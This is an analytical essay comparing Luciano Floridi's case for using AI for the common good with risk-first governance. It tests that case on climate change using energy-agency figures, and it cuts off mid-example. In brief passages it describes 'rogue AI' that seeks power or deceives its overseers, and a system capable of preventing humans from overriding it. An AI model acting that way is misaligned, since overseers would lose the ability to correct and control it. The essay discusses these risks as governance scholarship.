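# Floridi's case for AI in the service of the common good, compared with risk-first AI governance

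## What Floridi and risk-first writers disagree about

Luciano Floridi, an Italian philosopher, argues that societies should direct artificial intelligence towards shared problems such as climate change, disease and inequality, and that leaving AI unused out of fear is itself a harm. Risk-first writers hold that governance should prevent the worst things AI could do, including causing human extinction, before it promotes the benefits. Neither side rejects AI as such or opposes regulation, but they disagree about what kind of thing AI is, and much of their remaining disagreement follows from that.

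### Acting without understanding

Floridi founded the philosophy of information, which studies what information is and how it changes the way people know, act and live together. He taught at Oxford and now directs Yale's Digital Ethics Center, according to *Luciano Floridi*, an interview in the Argentine newspaper *Perfil* (Fontevecchia, 2026). He is also a professor at Bologna. In 2018 he chaired the committee of AI4People, a European initiative that proposed five ethical principles for AI. He served on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose guidelines, he says, became the ethical frame of the EU's AI Act. His book *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) sets out his position. In 2026 he won the international award of the Premio Strega Saggistica, an Italian prize for non-fiction, according to Italy's digital humanities association (AIUCD, 2026).

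In ISSNAF's *Luciano Floridi*, a September 2026 interview for a foundation of Italian scholars in North America, the interviewer credits that prize to his latest book, *La differenza fondamentale* ("The Fundamental Difference"). The title refers to the difference between acting and understanding. Floridi says our tradition assumed that anyone who acts well and on purpose must understand something of the action's point, if only as a sheepdog does when it rounds up sheep, and that AI broke this assumption. His phone plays chess incomparably better than he does, yet it has "the understanding of my grandmother's coffee pot". He calls this agency without intelligence, meaning that a machine completes a task successfully without understanding anything. He grants that machines have always worked mindlessly, but people now give them tasks that used to need a mind, such as translation, diagnosis and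 checking legal documents.

Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, distinguishes agency from mere mechanism by comparing ChatGPT with a sea wave. A wave changes the world but cannot learn to affect it differently or better, whereas ChatGPT can, because its developers tuned it by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out responses and shifts towards those that score well. Agency in this sense requires only success and improvement through feedback. Floridi argues that language models lack understanding because they process the form of a text statistically, while a human reader works with its meaning.

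In 2023 Floridi supported his thesis that AI works without understanding by pointing to its blunders. ChatGPT could not say who Laura's mother's only daughter was, and language models struggled with simple mathematics. By September 2026 he was listing "advanced maths" among the things machines do without understanding, so the thesis no longer depends on their mistakes. This makes it easier to defend, but less follows from it. If a machine can do advanced mathematics without any understanding, a lack of understanding sets no obvious limit on what machines can do, and a reader could accept Floridi's whole account of AI and still worry about its power.

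Some critics object to the word "agency". *Transforming Agency* (2024) argues that language models are not autonomous agents and includes a passage on the dangers of Floridi's phrase. His next step, from understanding to responsibility, matters more for governance. He argues that a system that understands nothing cannot answer for what it does. As he told ISSNAF, people can delegate the task but not the responsibility. The people who designed, bought and deployed the system must therefore answer for it, however hard it becomes to say which of them.

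### The common good and the cost of not using AI

The common good means the conditions that benefit all members of a society together, rather than only some. Both camps have used the phrase. In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) compared six earlier sets of AI principles and found it in two. One set came from a House of Lords committee, and the other from a 2017 conference at Asilomar held under the auspices of the Future of Life Institute. This nonprofit now campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

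AI for social good is a narrower idea. It covers AI that people design and use to reduce problems harming people or nature, or to enable socially preferable and sustainable development. Floridi devotes a chapter of his 2023 book to it, followed by chapters on climate change and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. He ends the book by arguing for combining "green", his name for care for all environments, with "blue", his name for digital technology.

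The AI4People committee divided the ways a society can get AI wrong into underuse, overuse and misuse. Underuse is using AI less than would be good, through fear, ignorance or poor regulation, and its opportunity cost is the benefit society gives up. Floridi and colleagues had in mind under-investment, heavy-handed law, and a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops. Overuse is harm from accidentally relying on AI too much, and misuse is harm from deliberately using it badly, in anything from email scams to cyber-warfare.

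The committee took all three seriously, but it also warned, as risk-first writers seldom do, that fear of overuse and misuse can itself cause underuse. Floridi still holds this view. In 2026 he told Fontevecchia that we should bring AI in intelligently and critically rather than try to stop it.

### Existential and catastrophic risk

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines existential risks as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the clearest case, but an irreversible collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia would also count. A new dark age, however terrible, would not count if humanity's potential survived. Ord argues that because existential catastrophes allow "no second chances", humanity cannot learn to avoid them by trial and error and must rely on foresight.

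Catastrophic risk is the wider term, for harm on a very large scale that need not be permanent or total. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, trace it to four sources:

- **Malicious use.** Someone sets out to cause mass harm, for instance with an engineered pathogen. In 2022 researchers took a drug-discovery system and changed it to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents.
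- **AI race.** Competition pushes states and companies to deploy unsafe systems, or to cede control to them, even though this is in no one's interest.
- **Organizational risks.** Accidents happen inside the bodies that build and run AI, as they did at Chernobyl and with the *Challenger* space shuttle.
- **Rogue AIs.** A system optimises a flawed objective, drifts from its original goals, seeks power as a means to some other end, or deceives the people who oversee it.

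Floridi's vocabulary can cover most of this list. Malicious use is misuse, and the AI4People paper names greed and adversarial geopolitics among the causes of harm. Rogue AI fits badly because the trouble starts in the system's own behaviour rather than in anyone's carelessness or ill will.

A risk-first approach gives priority to preventing outcomes like these. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a central goal of policy should be to avoid catastrophic risks "of any kind". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. The breadth of "any kind" matters because, the paper argues, the risks are independent of one another. Even if engineers solved misalignment, the problem of systems that pursue ends their developers or users did not intend, a small group could still get hold of an obedient AGI and use it to dominate the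 world. And if governments prevented that once, it could still happen later, after the systems, institutions and people involved had changed.

### From a ban to "risky surgery"

Agreement on priorities has not led to agreement on policy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in their 2025 book that whoever builds superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, they call for a strictly enforced international ban on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Yet MIRI acknowledges in its *Summary* of its draft treaty that AI capabilities bring "real benefits", and the draft explicitly permits narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and scientific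 discovery.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controllably, and there is strong public support. The statement opens with the hope that AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity". The accompanying release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, adds that such tools could help solve "our most pressing challenges", an aim nearly the same as Floridi's.

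Hendrycks and colleagues ask mainly for safety rules. They would restrict access to the most dangerous models, make developers legally liable for damage, and require companies to prove that AI is safe before deploying it in high-risk settings. They would not stop AI development, and they say they want the world to realise its benefits.

Then there is Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did as much as anyone to make existential risk a subject of study. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, concludes that people now alive should often accept even a high chance of catastrophe. He likens building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. His simplest model compares two life expectancies. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of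 a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives an expected 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching then lengthens expected life if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%.

That number is so high largely because of the assumed 1,400-year life expectancy. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the same inequality would cap the acceptable risk at 33%. Bostrom also doesn't recommend haste in every case. When he assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time, the best strategy in many versions of the model is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment.

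A bigger limitation is the choice of whose lives to count. In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view, which considers only people who already exist, and he notes that existential risk becomes a central concern once future generations are counted. Ord's case depends largely on those generations. In a discussion of the paper, one participant concedes that they would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. Häggström is harsher in *Full speed ahead*, where he calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances and describes the paper as a shock to people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk.

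Bostrom's argument has the same form as Floridi's complaint about underuse. Some 170,000 people die every day, and an unused technology saves none of them. But the benefit Bostrom has in mind comes from superintelligence, which Floridi does not expect, so the two could agree that caution harms people and still disagree completely about what to build.

### Five questions

Floridi and risk-first writers disagree first about whether very powerful AI is plausible. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about agents "far more intelligent than humans". Floridi thinks that enthusiasts and catastrophists both mistakenly treat AI as an intelligence on its way to surpassing us. Whether a ban on superintelligence looks prudent or pointless depends on who is right.

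Floridi and risk-first writers disagree about whether harm can come from AI systems as well as from people. Floridi places all responsibility with humans. Risk-first writers can accept this and still fear that a system may act against its makers' wishes, because who is responsible for an accident is a separate question from what caused it. Describing AI as agency without intelligence does not settle the disagreement either. A chess program pursues checkmate without understanding chess, and a more capable system might pursue a worse goal with just as little understanding.

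Even if both kinds of harm are real, someone has to weigh the benefits that caution gives up against a loss that nobody could undo. Societies can often adopt a neglected technology later, which favours waiting, but a patient who dies in the meantime will not benefit. The answer depends on probabilities and on how much future generations count, a question that even Bostrom and Ord approach from different starting points.

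Floridi also complains that predictions of doom and of panacea have drawn attention away from risks that are "concrete and dull", as he told ISSNAF. The Commission's expert group spent its time on bias, accountability and data governance, and "nobody needed a rogue superintelligence to fill the agenda". Settling whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms would take evidence of what governments discuss, fund and pass into law.

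The final disagreement is about what the rules should target. If AI is a tool whose effects depend on the people who design, buy and deploy it, the law should first regulate its uses, such as hiring, parole decisions and diagnosis. But if the danger lies in what the most capable models can do, no matter who holds them, the law has to cover the models themselves and the companies that train them, perhaps before anyone uses them.

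## AI as an answer to planetary problems, tested on climate change

Floridi's complaint that societies underuse AI is strongest where the need is greatest, and he and his co-authors often return to climate change. Energy analysts have estimated both AI's emissions and the emissions it could save, so the complaint can be tested more precisely here than in most cases.

### The argument and its premises

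Floridi treats AI as a product of human ingenuity that can do great good or, if no good purpose steers it, great harm. Written out as a list, his argument for turning it on planetary problems has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Planetary problems such as climate change are urgent, and nobody can solve them alone.
2. AI is a reservoir of agency that people can put to work on these problems.
3. Leaving the reservoir unused has a cost.
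4. The harms of AI come from how people design and use it, so people can govern them.
5. Societies should therefore develop AI for these ends, and govern the harms as they do so.

Much of this comes from the AI4People committee. Floridi and colleagues wrote that global problems increasingly have high coordination complexity, meaning that people can solve them only if everyone with a stake helps to design the solution, shares ownership of it and cooperates in bringing it about. Their examples include climate change, antimicrobial resistance and nuclear proliferation. They also described AI as a reservoir of "smart agency" that people could have "on tap", and compared its effect on our lives to that of engines. The engine comparison fits Floridi's view that AI acts without understanding. Just as an engine does the work of muscles without having any, a program can forecast rainfall well without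 understanding the climate.

The cost of underuse, in this case, is the warming that AI could have helped to prevent.

Floridi (2024) takes AI's environmental harms seriously in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the introduction to a set of special journal issues. Data centres need massive amounts of electricity for computing and cooling. Making the hardware takes rare earth minerals and water, and the damage adds up as the technology spreads. But every remedy he proposes is something people can decide to do. They can make computing more efficient, run it on renewable power, recycle the equipment, and use AI itself to support the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

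Floridi concludes that the alliance of green and blue "must be the human project for the twenty-first century". Green covers artificial environments as well as natural ones. *The AI gambit* (Cowls, Tsamados and colleagues, 2021) uses a wider definition, taken from an earlier essay by Floridi and Nobre, which also includes economic, social and political circumstances. On that definition a better-run city counts as green, so an AI project could serve the green-and-blue programme without changing emissions. A test on climate change therefore needs a narrower measure, namely tonnes of greenhouse gas.

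Floridi's premises also don't establish his conclusion. Something can be useful, harmful to do without and possible to regulate, and still do more harm than good. He needs the further claim that AI's benefits outweigh the harms that remain after regulation.

### The AI gambit

*The AI gambit*, which Floridi co-wrote, addresses that missing claim. In chess, a gambit is an opening in which a player gives up material, usually a pawn, for a better position. Cowls and colleagues think using AI against climate change has the same structure, because society accepts ethical risks, and possibly higher emissions, in exchange for a more effective response. The sacrifice comes first, and whether it proves worthwhile depends on "responsive, evidence-based, and effective governance".

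The paper surveys uses of AI up to 2021. In climate science, researchers had used it to forecast global mean temperature, El Niño and cloud behaviour, and to improve the approximations used in atmospheric simulations. For mitigation (cutting emissions), they had used it to save energy in the petrochemical industry, manage electricity grids, predict how much energy buildings would need, and assess carbon taxes and carbon markets before governments tried them. Google and Microsoft had used it to cut energy consumption in their own data centres, in some cases by up to 40%. For adaptation (coping with warming that will happen anyway), the uses included predicting wildfires, damage from heavy rain, demand for water and migration patterns.

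Cowls and colleagues acknowledge that little of this had been tried at full scale. Many of the studies showed only that a method could work in a computer simulation or on a small scale. When they searched the EU's database of funded research in November 2020, they found 122 current projects that dealt with both climate change and AI, in fields as distant as wine-growing and galactic astronomy. That count shows wide interest but doesn't measure any cut in emissions. The one overall estimate they give comes from a 2018 report by Microsoft and the consultancy PwC, which put the possible reduction in greenhouse gas emissions at 1.5% to 4% by 2030, compared with business as usual. That estimate is modest, even though Microsoft sells AI and so had an interest in a high number.

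"The AI Gambit" rates the ethical risks of using AI against climate change as fewer and milder than in medicine or criminal justice, since much climate data concerns weather and geography rather than people. The risks grow when a system deals with human behaviour. If a planner lets AI place charging stations according to where people already own electric cars, the stations will go to wealthier districts, and people in poorer districts will have even less reason to switch. Systems that control heating or store energy often work best with detailed, real-time data on energy demand, and such data can reveal how people live.

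The paper's emissions figures are dated, but the method Cowls and colleagues used is still instructive. They examined GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, which took about 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. The chip OpenAI used could in theory perform 28 × 10¹² operations a second, so a single chip would have needed about 355 years. They used the running time and the carbon intensity of the local grid to estimate that one training run on Microsoft's cloud in the western United States would have emitted about 224 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, as much as 49 American cars emit in a year. The same run would have emitted 93 tonnes in France and 942 in South Africa. Another research group used different assumptions and estimated 85 tonnes for the United States. The two American estimates differ because OpenAI had disclosed so little. Such secrecy was normal. In a sample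 of 100 papers from a leading AI conference in 2019, none reported carbon emissions.

Training runs turned out to be a smaller worry than data centres as a whole, which now emit about 180 million tonnes a year, roughly 800,000 times the estimate for GPT-3. Cowls and colleagues knew that everyday use might produce more emissions than training once millions of people relied on a model, but they left it out because research papers offered better data on training. They also repeated an International Energy Agency forecast that electricity demand from data centres could stay "nearly flat through 2022", but warned that efficiency gains might not keep up.

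The paper closes with 13 recommendations, most of them for EU policymakers. It recommends that the EU set up an observatory to record where AI is helping against climate change and what the results are. The EU should also set standards for a shared pool of climate data and spend part of its pandemic recovery fund on AI for climate action. If a system uses personal data or affects behaviour, auditors should examine it, its operators should publish what it optimises for, and the people affected should be able to contest it. The paper also addresses emissions, calling for carbon labels on AI models, greener data centres, and research grants that depend on applicants reporting their energy use. Journals and conferences should reward efficiency as well as accuracy.

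Cowls and colleagues' proposals are sensible, but they mostly aim to gather information and encourage good practice. None of them would limit the AI industry's total emissions. They also rely on Europe, while a large share of the emissions depends on decisions in the United States and China.

### What AI emits and what it could save

Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, after five years of growth at 12% a year, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). In 2025 their use rose by 17%, while global electricity demand rose by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. That brought their total to 485 terawatt-hours (TWh). The IEA's 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, projects 950 TWh for 2030, or about 3% of world demand. The agency's latest World Energy Outlook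 has a slightly higher figure of about 1,000 TWh, according to Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026).

How much carbon this emits depends on where the electricity comes from. Kitson reports that the IEA expects natural gas to supply around 60% of the power for data centres in the United States by 2030, and coal to supply nearly half of the power for AI data centres in China by the same year. In the EU, renewables should supply around 70%. In Louisiana, a large new gas plant is planned for a single Meta data centre, according to e-mc2.gr's *Power-hungry AI data centres seen driving demand for fossil fuels*.

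IEA analysts writing in RiEnergia, an Italian energy publication, estimate that data centres' electricity use emits around 180 million tonnes (Mt) of carbon dioxide a year, which could rise to as much as 500 Mt in 2035 if AI spreads rapidly. The IEA's 2026 projection for 2035 is around 350 Mt. The World Energy Outlook projects a 70% rise by 2030, which would mean about 300 Mt from a base of 180 Mt. All these figures count only emissions from electricity use, not those from making the chips and constructing the buildings.

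On the benefit side, the IEA estimated in 2025 that existing AI applications could cut emissions from the sectors that consume energy, such as industry and transport, by 1,400 Mt in 2035. PC Gamer's account of the report puts worldwide emissions from fuel combustion at about 35,000 Mt in 2024, so the saving would equal 4% of that. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) quotes a broader IEA estimate, a cut of around 5% in energy-related emissions in 2035. The uses behind these estimates include fitting more wind and solar power into the grid and finding methane leaks.

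The 350 Mt of emissions and the 1,400 Mt of savings are different kinds of estimate, so they don't show that AI saves four times what it emits. The emissions figure is a projection of a trend already under way. Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, although analysts have to estimate part of that total because companies disclose too little. The savings figure is a calculation of what would happen if firms everywhere adopted the tools, and the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) calls the method "exploratory" in the section's title. In a passage of the report quoted by the sustainability platform illuminem, the agency warned that there was "currently no momentum" towards such wide adoption, and that without the right conditions the total effect in 2035 "could be marginal".

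A year later, energy companies were still adopting AI too slowly to keep pace with the growth of data centres, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. In a survey by the IEA, these companies named a lack of digital skills as the biggest barrier. They also struggle with scattered data and worry about privacy and cybersecurity.

### How adoption and rebound change the balance

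When efficiency makes something cheaper, people tend to use more of it, which cancels part of the saving. Economists call this a rebound effect. A self-driving car may burn less fuel per kilometre than one driven by a person, but total emissions can rise if riding in it is so comfortable that commuters give up the train.

AI itself is an example. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. Replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres consume. Yet electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025, as more people took up AI and moved on to video generation, long chains of reasoning and agents, which can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text.

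Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on adoption and rebound. Let *u* be the share of the possible 1,400 Mt that firms actually achieve, *r* the share of that saving that rebound cancels, and *E* what data centres emit in 2035. Then

net saving = 1,400 × *u* × (1 − *r*) − *E*.

The table shows this calculation for the IEA's 2026 projection of 350 Mt and for its earlier rapid-adoption case of 500 Mt. The adoption and rebound values are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

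| Adoption (*u*) | Rebound (*r*) | Net saving if data centres emit 350 Mt | Net saving if they emit 500 Mt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1,050 Mt | 900 Mt |
| 50% | 0% | 350 Mt | 200 Mt |
| 50% | 30% | 140 Mt | −10 Mt |
| 25% | 0% | 0 Mt | −150 Mt |
| 25% | 30% | −105 Mt | −255 Mt |

With no rebound, AI breaks even at 25% adoption if data centres emit 350 Mt, and at about 36% if they emit 500 Mt. This overstates AI's emissions, because data centres also handle email, banking and films, and would emit a good deal without it. If AI is responsible only for the growth from 180 Mt to 350 Mt, it breaks even at 12%. Few technologies with proven uses stay below 12% adoption for a decade, so on this narrow accounting a net saving is more likely than not. It is likely to be small, though, since even the full 1,050 Mt would be only 3% of present emissions from fuel.

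A wider kind of rebound could cancel this saving. If AI makes economies grow faster, people will have more money and spend some of it on things that use energy. The IEA estimates that such growth could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035. It also estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 13 exajoules by then, or 3% of final consumption, again provided firms overcome the barriers. The two percentages have slightly different bases, but together they imply something between a 2% fall in energy use and a 1% rise, so AI could leave energy use roughly unchanged. Using more energy need not raise emissions if the energy is clean, and people would be richer, which Floridi would also count as a benefit.

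So the claim missing from Floridi's argument, that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, is only just plausible for climate change, and only if governments do a good deal to make it true. The IEA analysts in RiEnergia similarly think people have overstated both the fear that AI will supercharge climate change and the hope that AI alone will solve it. They say the possible savings fall far short of what the world's climate goals require.

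These numbers also bear on the dispute with risk-first writers. The 1,400 Mt comes from applications that already exist, many of them narrow tools for running a grid, a factory or a building. Much of the growth in electricity use comes from general-purpose systems that write, reason and act as agents. A society could therefore keep the savings the IEA has counted without building superintelligence. Most of the uses in *The AI gambit* seem to fall under the exemptions in MIRI's draft treaty. The benefits a halt might prevent are harder to estimate. The IEA's 2025 report looks at how AI could speed up work on better batteries, synthetic fuels, carbon capture and cement, and more capable models might make discoveries in these areas that today's cannot. The 1,400 Mt does not include any such discoveries.

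### Lack of capability or lack of political will

The most doubtful step in the argument is the inference that a planetary problem calls for a reservoir of agency. More agency helps if people are failing to stop climate change because they don't know how or because the work is too difficult, but it helps much less if they know what to do and won't do it.

Recent events offer some support for the second diagnosis. At COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya in November 2026, governments failed to adopt an electrification goal of "35% by 2035", according to Evans (2026) in *IEA*, an article on the climate news site Carbon Brief. The IEA's World Energy Outlook, published as the talks were closing, puts the world on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century. It also includes a scenario that starts from today's energy system, in which warming peaks at 1.7°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100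 after some decades above that level. This scenario assumes that governments do whatever the target requires, and it is not a forecast. Still, much of the difference between 1.5°C and 2.4°C comes from measures that governments could take but have not decided to take.

More encouragingly, the same outlook reports that global carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025 and that electrification is speeding up. Evans traces the recent push to the Hormuz crisis, which the IEA calls the largest energy shock in history. Many countries now see electrification as a way to secure their energy supply. Their motives changed much faster than their technology did, which again suggests that they had lacked will more than technology. But they could act on the new motive only because electric cars, solar panels and similar products were already on sale.

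A simple model shows how countries can be able to cut emissions and still lack the will to do so. Imagine ten equal countries. Each can cut its emissions at a cost of 5 units, and each country's cut brings a benefit of 1 unit to all ten, itself included. If every country cuts, each gains 10, pays 5 and ends up 5 ahead. But a country that stays out while the other nine cut gains 9 and pays nothing. Whatever the others do, each country is 4 units better off staying out, and if they all reason this way, nobody cuts and nobody gains. Knowing how to cut emissions doesn't help them unless they also have a way to bind one another to do it.

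Two changes would free them from the trap without an agreement. If technology brought the cost of a cut below 1, each country would make it for its own sake. An energy crisis can have the same effect by adding a private benefit worth more than 4, such as not depending on imported oil. Political will and capability are therefore partly interchangeable, because countries need very little will to adopt a technology that is cheap enough. This is the best defence of Floridi's argument. On this view, the most important use of AI is helping to make clean energy cheaper than the alternative, which matters more than trimming a few per cent from existing consumption.

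One limit of this defence is that AI can also lower the cost of fossil fuels. Fatih Birol, the IEA's executive director, writes in the foreword to *Energy and AI* that AI already helps energy companies with exploration and production, and the report has a section on oil and gas supply. If AI is a reservoir of agency, oil and gas companies can draw on it too. The IEA also concludes that energy policies and technologies affect demand far more than any AI-driven boost to growth would.

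Tsamados, co-lead author of *The AI gambit*, takes up this problem in a policy paper of his own. He warns against solutionism, the writer Evgeny Morozov's term for recasting a complicated social situation as a neat problem that the right algorithm can solve. Tsamados thinks that many projects in AI for social good risk this mistake, but that discarding AI's potential because of such risks would be self-defeating. This position is reasonable for any single project, but it doesn't settle whether AI can help with the political part of the problem, the part that Floridi's phrase "coordination complexity" refers to.

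Governing AI's harms runs into the same difficulty. Floridi is right that people choose whether a data centre runs on coal or wind. But the governments that he and his co-authors ask to control AI's emissions have struggled for decades to control emissions in general. People may not govern a harm even when they can, and the gambit succeeds only if they do.

### Can people nudge themselves?

Floridi's reply to this objection was already in the AI4People paper, where he and his colleagues argued that AI can help with coordination itself. They thought that societies might soon have to choose between engineering the climate directly and designing social frameworks that encourage a drastic cut in emissions. An algorithmic system could support the second option by nudging people, which means steering their choices without forbidding anything. But people must choose the system for themselves, which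 the paper compares to setting an alarm clock or not buying chocolate when on a diet. Floridi and his colleagues write that self-nudging is the best form of nudging and "the only one that preserves autonomy".

For some purposes the idea is convincing. A town might vote to make renewable electricity the standard tariff, and let software run its residents' heat pumps and charge their cars when the wind is blowing. Most residents may want to use less fossil fuel but never get round to it. The software would carry out a decision they had already made, and anyone who disagreed could switch it off. Machines are good at tasks like this that need constant small adjustments and hardly any judgement.

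But an alarm clock is harmless to autonomy because the person who sets it is the person it wakes. In a society, a majority would be setting it for everyone, including people who voted against it. That may be legitimate, as many laws are, but it is no longer self-nudging. Between countries, the comparison does not hold at all. A dieter who buys chocolate acts against his own considered wish, whereas a country that stays out of a climate agreement may be doing what its government wants, as in the model of the ten countries, where a country always does better by staying out. Nudges help people do what they have already resolved to do, so they can help only once the political will exists.

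AI could help more with another part of coordination, checking what other countries do. Countries are more willing to pay for emissions cuts if they can see that their rivals are paying too. *The AI gambit* mentions systems that predict carbon emissions and monitor carbon removal from the air, and detecting methane leaks would serve the same purpose. In the model, good monitoring would let each country promise to cut only as long as the others did. A country that stayed out would then lose the benefits of everyone else's cuts, so cooperation could become the better choice. Governments would still have to negotiate the agreement and stand by the threat to stop cutting if others did.

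Floridi now takes the danger of algorithmic nudging more seriously than the committee did in 2018, when the AI4People paper warned that relentless nudging could erode self-determination. In 2024 he named the wider problem hypersuasion, meaning AI's power to shape what people believe and choose by tailoring what it shows them. He listed it among the unprecedented problems AI has created, and his examples include food, lifestyle and voting. An operator whose system has learned to persuade millions of households to use less energy could use what it learned for other ends. For the nudges to count as self-chosen, operators would at a minimum have to publish what the system optimises for and let people contest it, as Cowls and colleagues propose. People would also need to be able to leave without a penalty, though the system would do less for the climate as more of them left.

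## The AI4People framework and its five principles

In 2018 the AI4People committee proposed five principles for every use of AI. Letting people see what a nudging system optimises for applies one of them, explicability, and letting people leave the system applies another, autonomy. The committee drew on the work of the Future of Life Institute, a risk-first group, so the principles also show how Floridi and his colleagues absorbed that group's warnings into a framework for the common good.

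### Six documents, 47 principles

By 2018, many organisations had published principles for AI. In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) feared that this would create a "market for principles" in which companies would choose the ones they liked. The AI4People committee's 12 experts therefore combined existing lists instead of writing another. They looked for documents that were less than three years old, dealt with AI's effects on society as a whole, and came from reputable bodies that were at least national in scope and included many kinds of participants.

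They chose six documents: the Asilomar principles, the House of Lords report, the Montreal Declaration, a 250-contributor treatise from the engineers' association IEEE, a statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, and the tenets of the Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, academics and civil society groups. Together, the documents yielded 47 principles.

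The committee then compared the 47 principles with the four principles of bioethics, which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress popularised in 1979. *PrinciplismQA* (2025), a paper on how well language models handle medical ethics, defines the four as doctors' duties to respect a patient's right to make informed decisions (autonomy), avoid causing unnecessary harm (non-maleficence), act in the patient's best interest (beneficence), and distribute care fairly (justice). Floridi and colleagues concluded that these four, plus a new principle of explicability, captured the meaning of all 47.

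Floridi and Cowls called the overlap between the documents "impressive and reassuring", but it depends partly on the sample. They acknowledge that every document came from a global initiative or a Western liberal democracy. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) describes a larger survey of 84 documents, which found agreement forming around a different five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility, and privacy. That agreement was mostly about avoiding harm and answering for it, and it did not include beneficence, the principle that makes a failure to use AI a moral failure.

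### Four opportunities and their risks

Before setting out principles, the committee named four things AI can increase and paired each with something that overusing or misusing AI can damage.

| AI can increase | Bad use can damage | How this might happen |
|---|---|---|
| Self-realisation | Human abilities | Automation frees people from drudgery, as the washing machine did, but doctors and pilots who rely on it lose their skills |
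| Human agency | Human responsibility | People get more done, but treat automated decisions about parole or credit as beyond anyone's understanding |
| What societies can achieve | Human control | AI helps to cure diseases and organise transport, but people hand over so much that they can no longer spot or correct errors |
| Social cohesion | Self-determination | AI helps people coordinate, but they change their behaviour to suit the machines' routines |

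The committee worried less about old job skills becoming obsolete than about how fast the change would happen and how unequally its burdens would be shared. It also argued that people don't always lose agency when they delegate some of it to a machine, since a person with good tools can often do more.

Underuse is a separate risk that applies to all four opportunities. Floridi and colleagues assume that the "use" of AI means good use, and that societies underuse AI when they fall short of its potential for "the wrong reasons". A government therefore underuses AI if it bans a system out of panic, but not if it bans the system because it is dangerous. Calling a restriction underuse can't show that it is a mistake, since someone must first show that the fear behind it is misplaced. A supporter of a ban on superintelligence could accept the whole framework and still deny that the ban is underuse.

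### The five principles

**Beneficence** means that AI should promote well-being, preserve dignity and sustain the planet. The six documents differ on who should benefit. The Montreal Declaration includes "all sentient creatures", and the European Group adds future generations and the basic conditions for life on Earth.

**Non-maleficence** means avoiding harm, which differs from doing good because an unused machine can avoid harm without helping anyone. Privacy is the most common concern, and five of the six documents make it a separate principle. Floridi and colleagues found the documents unclear about whether to guard against "Frankenstein or his monster", meaning the people who develop AI or the technology itself. They answered that harm from both should be prevented, including harm from "the unpredicted behaviour of machines". Non-maleficence therefore covers an AI system that goes wrong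 by itself, which has no obvious place in the scheme of overuse and misuse.

**Autonomy** works differently in AI than in medicine. Patients usually lose autonomy against their will, when they are too ill to decide for themselves, but people who adopt AI give up some decisions willingly. The committee proposed a "decide-to-delegate" model, in which people first choose which decisions to keep. They may hand over others when they have a strong enough reason, such as better results, but they must always be able to take those decisions back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot. The Asilomar principles contain almost the same idea, that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". The model assumes that people will be able to take decisions back. Risk-first writers fear a system capable enough to stop them, in which case a right to override would offer little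 protection.

**Justice** has at least three meanings in the documents, and a policy can satisfy one but fail another. It can mean using AI to correct past wrongs such as discrimination, sharing the benefits of AI, or preventing AI from causing new harms, such as harm to social insurance.

**Explicability** is the committee's addition. It combines intelligibility (how a system works) with accountability (who is responsible for the way it works). Floridi and colleagues thought AI needed this principle because a small fraction of humanity is designing technologies that change the lives of nearly everyone else. They also argued that the other four principles depend on it. People need some understanding of what a system does to tell whether it does good or harm, and they need to know how it would act in their place to choose sensibly whether to delegate a decision to it. Justice also requires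 them to know whom to hold to account when something goes wrong.

### A hospital considers a diagnostic system

Suppose a hospital is considering a system that examines photographs of moles and flags the ones that look cancerous. *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) reports that one such system outperforms dermatologists but does poorly on dark skin.

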